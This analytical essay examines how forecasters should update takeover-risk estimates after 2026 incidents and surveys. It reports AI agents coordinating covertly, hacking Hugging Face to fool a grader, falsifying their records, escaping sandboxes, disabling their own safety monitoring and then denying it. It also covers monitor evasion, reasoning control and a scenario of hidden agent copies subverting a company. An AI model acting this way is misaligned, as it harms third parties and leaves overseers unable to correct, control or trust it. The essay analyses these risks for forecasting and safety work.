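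Much of the sceptics' confidence comes from expecting powerful AI to arrive much later. Asked when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close, with sceptics giving a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI and the concerned group 40%. A sceptic who came to expect such powerful AI in the 2040s could no longer count on people having several more centuries to notice and correct problems.

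The eight superforecasters in the conditional-trees surveys also took part in this study, and the expert groups overlapped substantially, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers collected between 19 May and 10 June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face hack. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure. Such an event need not involve misalignment, so the chance of a warning specifically about takeover is lower.

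Both expert groups thought that if the event happens, there is a 25% chance of it coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for the experts, and slightly more for the superforecasters. These estimates are well below Lifland's 75% for a warning shot, though he set no minimum number of deaths or date.

Experts and superforecasters expected governments to act sooner. They gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. If the chance of a major harm event by then is at most 16%, the chance that governments impose a restriction without such an event is at least 34%. Some forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived.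 Others thought such voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count towards the survey question because the company had already released the models, but it shows that a government can restrict a model quickly when it already has the legal power. Restricting one release is also a much smaller step than pausing research, which neither group in the 2023 study gave more than a 5% chance of happening by 2030.

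The survey also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly enough by then to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. Some who gave low numbers expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one this large occurred, so their figures already account for warning shots.

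### How long the response window might be

Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028. In a survey from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

These dates are for different events, so someone could accept both 2028 and 2047. AI might automate research long before it masters every kind of office work, since software companies can reorganise quickly around automated research. But Kokotajlo expects automated research to lead to superintelligence soon afterwards, which would bring the broader milestone forward to about 2030. The panel's medians imply that most of its members reject at least one part of his view.

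The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. Many of its provisions took effect later. The Commission's power under Article 93 to have a general-purpose model restricted or recalled took effect only in August 2026, 63 months after the proposal.

If the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 was the warning, and a government proposed a similar law that month, the law would enter into force in October 2029 at the same pace, and the power to recall models would follow in October 2031. If AI automates research at the end of 2028 and takeoff lasts a year, takeover-capable systems arrive at the end of 2029. The law would then be two months old, and the recall power, its most useful, would be nearly two years away. If those systems arrive in 2047 instead, legislators would have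 time to complete the whole process almost four times.

Kokotajlo thinks automated research is as likely as not to come after 2028, so a forecaster should estimate how likely the law is to arrive first rather than treat the median date as a deadline. Suppose that chance is 40% if AI progress is rapid and 95% if it is slow, and that the two are equally likely. The law then arrives in time in about 68% of futures. If the risk is 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, as the median expert thought for a global AI catastrophe, those futures contain only 49% of the risk. The chance of a timely response therefore overstates how much of the danger a slow law could address.

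A government could gain time by using powers it already has, as the United States did in June, or by drafting a law before the warning. In the example, starting the draft two years earlier would bring the recall power forward from October 2031 to October 2029, just before takeover-capable systems arrive.

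## What followed the 2026 incidents

All of these forecasts were guesses about how people would react to a visible failure. Such a failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in is the best-documented test so far of whether warnings come and whether people heed them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on a task by itself, and tried to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8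 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. Within hours they found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool this grader. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

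The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the company locked the last of them out on 13 July. In between, they ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had to replace its credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the attack to law enforcement. 80,000 Hours concludes that the company and its customers suffered no major damage.

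OpenAI noticed something was wrong on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had set up their message board and six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It first detected other agents, which had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. Staff who investigated that activity connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July.

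Agents had first left messages for one another on 12 May, and a team inside OpenAI saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, in late May. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared system and crashed it. Security staff repaired the system and let testing resume, but the people leading the repair did not know about the message board or understand its significance. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

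OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, and it began shutting down the tests on the day it noticed them, but it lacked a timely alarm. Most of the attacking agents had stopped by themselves early on 12 July, and 80,000 Hours reports that nobody knows why. For a takeover estimate, this is a case where correction came too late to affect the outcome and the harm stayed small for other reasons.

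OpenAI already used AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched them on for these tests. It later ran its current monitors on the records and concluded that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both the probability that a safeguard works and the probability that the company uses it where it matters. If a monitor catches 90% of dangerous activity in the tests it covers, but covers only 60% of them, it catches 54% overall.

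### Other incidents, and how long they stayed hidden

After OpenAI's disclosure, other organisations checked their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three cases in which its models had left a test environment and intruded on real companies. It blamed a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator. Meta found that its models had done the same, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. In one of them, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.

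The institute's rate of 8% is far above Anthropic's rate of about one run in 47,000, perhaps partly because the institute ran its test with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes a replay in which researchers told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the model attacked just as often. This counts against the idea that the model had mistaken a real target for part of the exercise.

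OpenAI's earlier incidents took longer to come out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents make about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, to share answers and ways of escaping | May and June | 4 September, from independent researchers |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, a software service | About May | OpenAI confirmed it on 11 September |
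| An OpenAI agent breaches a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | June | September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent escapes a test environment again | 20 September | 25 September, from OpenAI |

OpenAI maintains that the agents involved with RubyGems carried out only "benign tasks". The Australian government did not know about the Medicare case until September, *Information Age* reports. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

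*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that the public might never have heard of the July attack if Hugging Face had kept quiet. That may be true of this attack, but it is hard to keep so many incidents secret. If each of 100 affected organisations independently had only a 3% chance of going public, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that the organisations know what happened to them, and some learned of it only because OpenAI told them. Agents that hid their activity better could therefore make a public warning much less likely, even if attacks were just as common.

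### The response in date order

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| July | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed law |
| 28 July | 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to build the tools for slowing AI development | Words |
| Late July to August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | Voluntary act |
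| 4 August | The White House briefs companies on reviews of new models before release | Voluntary scheme |
| 10 August | 30 members of the House of Representatives send OpenAI 23 questions | Inquiry |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that its largest planned training run is on hold | Voluntary act |
| 27 August | More than 100 companies call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks | Words |
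| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | Proposed law |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI | Inquiry |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees | Words |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses frontier training again | Voluntary act |
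| November | *Information Age* reports that Australia is planning a crackdown on AI | Government plan |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes new safety reviews and a ban on live internet access during frontier training | Voluntary act |

None of the steps in the table legally required a developer to make its models safer. The European Commission's power to recall models took effect in August, but under a law it had proposed in 2021, before the incidents. The steps therefore do not count as a serious response under the response formula, though they did affect at least one company's actions.

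### How much OpenAI slowed down

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, on the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to many more tests and training runs. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

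The Hugging Face attack was only one reason for OpenAI's new safeguards. On 7 August the company decided that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have "critical" hacking abilities. Its internal policy already committed it to pause development at that level, and it told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack. A forecaster who expects companies to keep such commitments has already allowed for some of the August pause under developer caution, and would count that part twice by treating the whole pause as a response to a warning shot.

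OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after giving it that rating and eight days after publishing its account of the attack. Franzen (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AGI era* that the company thought the model probably marked the arrival of AGI. According to Nolan, OpenAI was already training a more powerful model by then. Competitors also kept releasing models. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 in August, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the same time as Astra.

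On 20 September an OpenAI agent that should have had no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. The escape was minor, but Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that it was the first OpenAI had reported since tightening its controls in August. OpenAI paused its frontier training again, and this time it also stopped running its most capable models.

OpenAI used the second pause to set teams of agents to work on breaking out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some of the agents escaped and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI patched the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. A pause like this should lower an estimate of risk, because staff used the time to make the systems safer. The news reports of the restart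 do not mention whether it included the large training run that OpenAI had put on hold in August.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. In AI 2040's Plan C, the leading company slows down for at least a month to work on safety, so OpenAI came close to the minimum, although in two parts, the first of which covered only some of its work. Lifland's 15-point difference between Plan C and racing does not apply to these pauses, because he assumes that developers slow down when AI is close to automating AI research. The systems that researchers can study during a pause in 2026 are less dangerous, and rivals may catch up before the more dangerous ones arrive.

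The later measures could have a longer effect. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before they continue it. Ideally this documentation would become a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had begun using safety cases and had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety standards. However, OpenAI wrote these rules for itself and can change them if a competitor pulls ahead.

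### What happened in Washington

Politicians did not react strongly at first. Altman visited Congress soon after the disclosure to preview a new model. A reporter asked whether the Hugging Face attack had come up, and the answer, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, was "Not really." Seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its role, a senator had opened an investigation and others in Congress had proposed a ban on superintelligence.

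More information came out after the July attack. OpenAI gave further details at a security conference on 5 August, the independent investigators published their report on 26 August, and outsiders revealed the wiki incident on 4 September. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic then brought the subject to millions of people. 80,000 Hours notes that by 14 September a YouGov poll had found half of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race. This sequence fits the suggestion, in the 2020 discussion of warning shots, that a series of smaller events is more likely to persuade people than a single shock. It also makes it hard to tell how much of the reaction was due to the July attack.

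The proposals differed greatly in how much they would reduce the risk of takeover. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down their models. In July OpenAI already had that ability, but did not know it needed to use it. The act would help more if a company had lost the means of stopping its agents or refused to stop them. The Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit superintelligence altogether and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would remove much more of the risk if governments could enforce it everywhere, but it also has more powerful opponents. In *AI #185* Mowshowitz wrote that it was suddenly "not so crazy" to think such a ban might pass.

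In an invented example, a kill-switch law with a 50% chance of passing that would remove 4% of the risk and a ban with a 4% chance of passing that would remove half of it each lower the total risk by 2% on average. Campaigners who want to reduce takeover risk therefore cannot choose between them based only on their chances of passing.

The White House offered companies a pre-release review of a model's hacking abilities, lasting up to 30 days, but did not publish the details. Officials describe the scheme as voluntary, but Mowshowitz read it as mandatory in practice. The Center for AI Safety points out that the government had already tried more than once to restrict access to particular models. A draft executive order under which frontier developers would regulate themselves had stalled by the end of August, according to Transformer's *Think people hate AI now?*.

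A review that starts shortly before release would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved. The reviews and the companies' pledge also focus on hacking ability, which people can misuse too, rather than on why a model would attack without instructions. Both measures could still make a takeover somewhat harder.

### The July letter and Amodei's call to slow down

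The employees' letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to prepare the tools for a slowdown but did not ask it to begin one. The signatories worried that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the signatories besides Amodei included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

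On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay with the same title, arguing that companies must slow how fast they make models more capable. Altman agreed. This matters for the models of racing because it suggests that at least two leading companies might prefer to slow down together. But a public statement doesn't assure either company that the other is really holding back, and the RAND model requires that assurance. An agreement between the two companies also wouldn't bind Meta, Google or Chinese developers.

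Some investors replied that the leading companies were talking about a slowdown to obtain regulations that would protect them from competitors. A cap on progress would favor whoever was ahead when it began, but that motive doesn't explain why so many ordinary employees signed the July letter, or why OpenAI stopped its own training while rivals continued. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no company had a robust solution and that Anthropic should act as if the attack had happened to it.

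### Lost control or poor containment?

People who accept these facts interpret them differently. Soares and 80,000 Hours regard the attack as a warning that developers are losing control of AI. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and the technology site Techdirt reject the word "rogue" and blame poor containment and badly specified tasks. Others suspected OpenAI's motives. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the company's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

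OpenAI's own account provides good evidence for the containment view. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so unsolved tasks account for much of the behaviour. The company had also left out safeguards that it gives its customers. When it added the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven agents would have taken part instead of 700, and they might never have found one another.

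But poor containment explains how the agents could attack Hugging Face better than why they did. Wijk and colleagues found agents that wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly took part. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that might help others. Between three and six briefly considered alerting a human to the misconduct, but none did.

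The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small, successful falsifications. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated grader, not people. But the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to help read the records, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

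Some agents refused to participate, and others argued against particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI cites this as evidence that some ethical limits survived. This is encouraging, but the refusals did not stop the attack, and a swarm can succeed even if many members decline to help. In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) sees the agents' cooperation as the main reason for concern, and fears that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people do.

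The two views lead to different estimates only if one is treated as the whole explanation. If poor containment is the whole problem, better containment should remove most of the danger, and the risk depends on whether companies pay for it. If models also tend to pursue their goals by forbidden means, more capable models will put more pressure on the same barriers. The September escape is modest evidence for the second possibility, since it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening those barriers. But it came through another gap in the controls, so poor containment could also explain it.

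### What the attack adds to the older debate about warnings

The attack was too mild to qualify as a warning shot under the definitions Kokotajlo and Hubinger first used, because it killed nobody and the model most responsible was for internal use only. Yet the number of casualties did not predict the reaction well, since OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and it drew far more attention from governments than the Sydney chatbot's threats had.

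Hubinger had predicted that uniform systems would coordinate and would wait to act until they could win. The July agents, mostly copies of a single model, did coordinate, but they acted early and for no benefit because they had misjudged how the grader worked. This supports the argument that systems with uneven abilities will make visible mistakes. It is weaker evidence about patient systems, because the agents were trying to pass a test before their time ran out and had little reason to wait.

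Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks there may not be another warning this clear. She subtitled her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence "It's a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". Platformer reports that the incident feels to her more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. The figure refers to how many of the necessary behaviours have already appeared, not the probability of a takeover.

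Cotra extrapolates from the July attack to a takeover of the AI company itself. If agents made another jump of the same size in cooperation, ambition and deception, they might try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company. She expects them to be capable of this within about six months, by the end of February 2027. The group could then recruit more capable models as the company trained them, try to make those models loyal to it, and weaken the company's monitoring so that the group could grow.

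Between 13 and 19 July, agents took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Of the summer's events, this intrusion is the most relevant to this scenario and the least understood, and Cotra's team did not investigate it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out that the public evidence does not rule out that agents left hidden copies running there. He doubts they did, because he thinks the consequences would already be obvious.

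But Cotra's scenario requires several more steps. The July agents did not hide well from Hugging Face, and OpenAI stopped the later group after an ordinary security alert exposed it. To keep a group hidden for months, agents would need to use a lot of computing power without being noticed and keep their aims for longer than a single test. A forecaster could accept that the incident was halfway to takeover in Cotra's sense and still give the remaining half a low probability.

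### Did forecasters change their estimates?

The summer's effect would be easiest to measure if the same forecaster published a probability of takeover before and after it and explained the change. Most published changes of mind are described in words instead. *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) gives as its first reason that AI systems are "already out of control". The Effective Altruism Forum author quoted above became more confident that companies cannot regulate themselves, but already believed this before the attack. Christiano also became much more worried, but his 2026 warning about losing control gives no figure to compare with his earlier 15%.

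One author did publish two estimates, but they are a year apart. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, new evidence raised the author's estimate only modestly. Most of the increase came from dropping an earlier discounting method, which the author decided had cut the estimate by more than a factor of ten. A reader who saw only the two estimates could easily attribute the whole increase to events.

Kokotajlo had already revised a different estimate, the likelihood that policymakers will adopt Plan A, according to Lawfare's introduction to an August interview with him. The introduction gives neither the size nor the direction of the change. If he now thought this policy response twice as likely, his overall estimate of the chance of takeover could fall even if the attack had made him more worried about racing.

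The conditional forecasts from 2024 are a rough substitute for the missing comparisons. The agents' falsified records seem to fit one of the warning shots in *Conditional Trees*, the discovery of deceptive behaviour by a leading company's AI system, although that depends on the study's detailed rules. If they do fit, the study's multipliers imply that the experts' average probability of extinction should rise from 17% to about 19%, and the superforecasters' from 0.25% to 0.8%. The two groups would therefore remain far apart even if they reacted exactly as they had predicted.

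A small revision may be reasonable. A forecaster who was already 90% sure that agents would someday attack a real company learns little when they do, and should adjust mainly for how much sooner or more alarming the attack was than expected. Cotra had long taken the risk of takeover seriously, but she learned from the details of this incident, which she found far more severe than she had expected, both in what the agents were trying to do and in what they achieved.

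In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from just before the attack, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's first release by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. The institute could put the same question to the same people again to see whether a real warning had made them expect governments to act sooner. The White House review would not settle the survey question, because a company can join it voluntarily and still release its model.

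### Adding one case to the record

Two of the four precedents, which include aviation and nuclear power, led to a serious response, giving an estimated 50% chance of one. Under the same method, a serious response to the July attack would raise that estimate only to 57%, and a failure to respond would lower it only to 43%. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 90% or 10% because of this one summer must be relying on more than the count of precedents.

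It is also too early to conclude that the incidents failed to prompt a serious response. OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, so by early December people had had about four and a half months to respond. Of the four binding rules described earlier, only the order to American pipeline operators came that quickly. A forecaster might start with a 50% chance that a serious response is coming, and assume that if it is, it has a one-in-four chance of arriving within four and a half months. If no binding rule has appeared by then, the forecaster should lower the 50% only to 43%.

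In some ways, the attack was easier to respond to than a later one may be. By the MIRI team's criteria, it was easy to attribute to AI, because the agents had left tens of thousands of messages and their reasoning was on record. It also did little damage, which gave companies and legislators a chance to act before anyone was badly hurt but also made it easier for them to wait. An attack that killed people would put more pressure on governments, though not necessarily towards restraint.

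Nobody can observe what would have happened without the attack. Some of the reaction would probably have come anyway, because in the same few months OpenAI concluded that Astra might be critically dangerous, AI produced famous mathematical results, and Coxon resigned in public. If a forecaster thinks there was a 60% chance of Congress considering a ban on superintelligence in 2026 with the attack and a 30% chance without it, then the attack accounts for only half of the 60%.

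Companies' reactions to repeated failures may be better evidence than laws, because they come more often. In September, OpenAI responded to a much smaller escape than July's by pausing for almost as long as it had the first time and shutting down its most capable models completely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to become used to escapes, and the opposite happened at OpenAI. Two pauses are too few to establish a trend, and public attention in September may have made the second one easier to justify. If OpenAI and its competitors still pause for minor escapes when fewer people are watching, forecasters will have reason to give more weight to developer caution.

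## Outside reviews of how much credit company safeguards deserve

Outsiders can see a company pause its training, but they see very little of how it monitors and restricts its models. A forecaster who lowers a takeover estimate because of those safeguards has to trust what companies publish or the findings of the few evaluators given access. Anthropic set out its case at length in its *Risk Report* of August 2026, and the evaluation group METR reviewed that case in October.

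### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

The 186-page report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. They included an internal system, Model 2, which appeared more powerful than Mythos and which the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

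Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would probably be bad at doing serious harm unnoticed. Anthropic also expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and thinks severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely to be "pervasive", meaning present in nearly everything a model does. For hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low.

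Anthropic next claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment were known or limited to certain contexts. It considers this only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is hidden and pervasive, so by its own account safeguards deserve the least credit in the case that most resembles a takeover. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately engineering a misaligned model.

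Anthropic judges pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" by combining four lines of evidence. Taken alone, experience with earlier models and alignment tests on the current ones each make it "unlikely", while work with adversarially designed training and a review of how the company trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they are independent. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, and each line is three times as likely to look reassuring for an aligned model as for a misaligned one. Four independent lines lower the chance of misalignment to just over 1%. If one flaw could make all four look reassuring, they may be worth little more than a single line, which lowers it only to 25%.

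Anthropic names a possible flaw of this kind. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand their monitoring better, than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test can pass it whatever its aims. This would undermine tests of behaviour much more than an examination of the training process, so the four lines should still be worth more than one.

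### METR's verdict

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

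That last doubt greatly reduces what a forecaster can learn from a rating of "low". Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that a company with safe models would report a low risk 95% of the time. If the company's methods would wrongly produce a low rating in only 10% of dangerous cases, the forecaster's estimate falls from 10% to about 1% after seeing that rating. If they would do so in 70% of dangerous cases, it falls only to about 8%.

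METR based its review only on the internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

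In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it doubted Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse, and in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields.

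METR's other reviews also relied on facts about particular models. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk was low partly because Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had limited abilities. In its review of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gave some weight to weeks of public use without a major incident. That is sensible evidence about a model already in use, but no one can gather it before releasing a new model, and the first major incident might be a takeover attempt.

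Anthropic has a more favourable view of its monitors. After the UK AI Security Institute caught Mythos 5 attacking a real software project during a test, the company said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This may well be true, because the attack was conspicuous. If so, the monitors can catch a model that makes little effort to hide, which is easier than catching one that tries to hide.

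### Why credit for limited capabilities runs out

By definition, a takeover-capable system has the abilities that METR thought the July models lacked. Forecasters estimating the chance of takeover once such systems exist therefore cannot rely on METR's main reason for reassurance. They are left with the evidence about alignment and safeguards, which METR found inadequate.

An invented example shows how quickly the estimate can change. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company's model has severe hidden misalignment, a 1% chance that such a model is both able and inclined to attempt a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that safeguards then fail:

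0.05 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.02%

A later model is just as likely to be misaligned but much more capable, so the 1% becomes 50%. The risk rises fiftyfold, to 1%, although the company's alignment training and safeguards are as good as before. If the more capable model also defeats the safeguards 80% of the time, the risk is 2%.

Safeguards that work 60% of the time remove 0.03 percentage points of risk from the first model and 1.5 points from the second. If they work 20% of the time, they remove 0.5 points from the second. How well safeguards work therefore matters most for future models, and nobody has tested safeguards on those models yet.

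The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The report offers the same kind of reassurance as METR, and it was published before the summer's incidents. By June, METR (2026) was reporting that AI agents could complete tasks that would take people weeks, recreating complex programs without seeing the original code.

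How long limited capabilities keep the risk low depends on the pace of improvement as well as the current level. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes a METR study of Anthropic's internal data, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. If limited capabilities would have kept the risk low for another four years at the old pace, they would do so for two years at double the pace, about three years at 1.3 times the pace, and 16 months at three times the pace.

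Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Both findings can be correct, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But they are a poor basis for assuming that the risk will stay low for a decade.

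### Oversight is getting harder

Safeguards could keep their value if monitoring improved as fast as the models did, but recent evidence mostly suggests that it is not keeping up. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, examined how people might lose the ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. It drew on 25 interviews with experts, according to the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. In December, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their written reasoning reveals. It said other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning as a means of oversight.

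OpenAI has measured part of this change. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a March study in which researchers asked 13 models to alter their written reasoning. The models had little control over it, and the best succeeded about 15% of the time. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 61% of the time on reasoning of a certain length, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

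OpenAI's researchers treat a model's ability to control its written reasoning as an indirect sign of risk, not as proof that the model wants to deceive, Inc. Russia reports. In some of their tests, models with more control were no better at getting past monitors. For a takeover estimate, this ability weakens the evidence that a model is safe without being evidence that the model is dangerous.

It also makes good news harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra behaved better or that the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if the two models misbehaved equally often. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators need to estimate how much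 misbehaviour the monitor misses in each model.

In October OpenAI disclosed that its agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company said this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish its job, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

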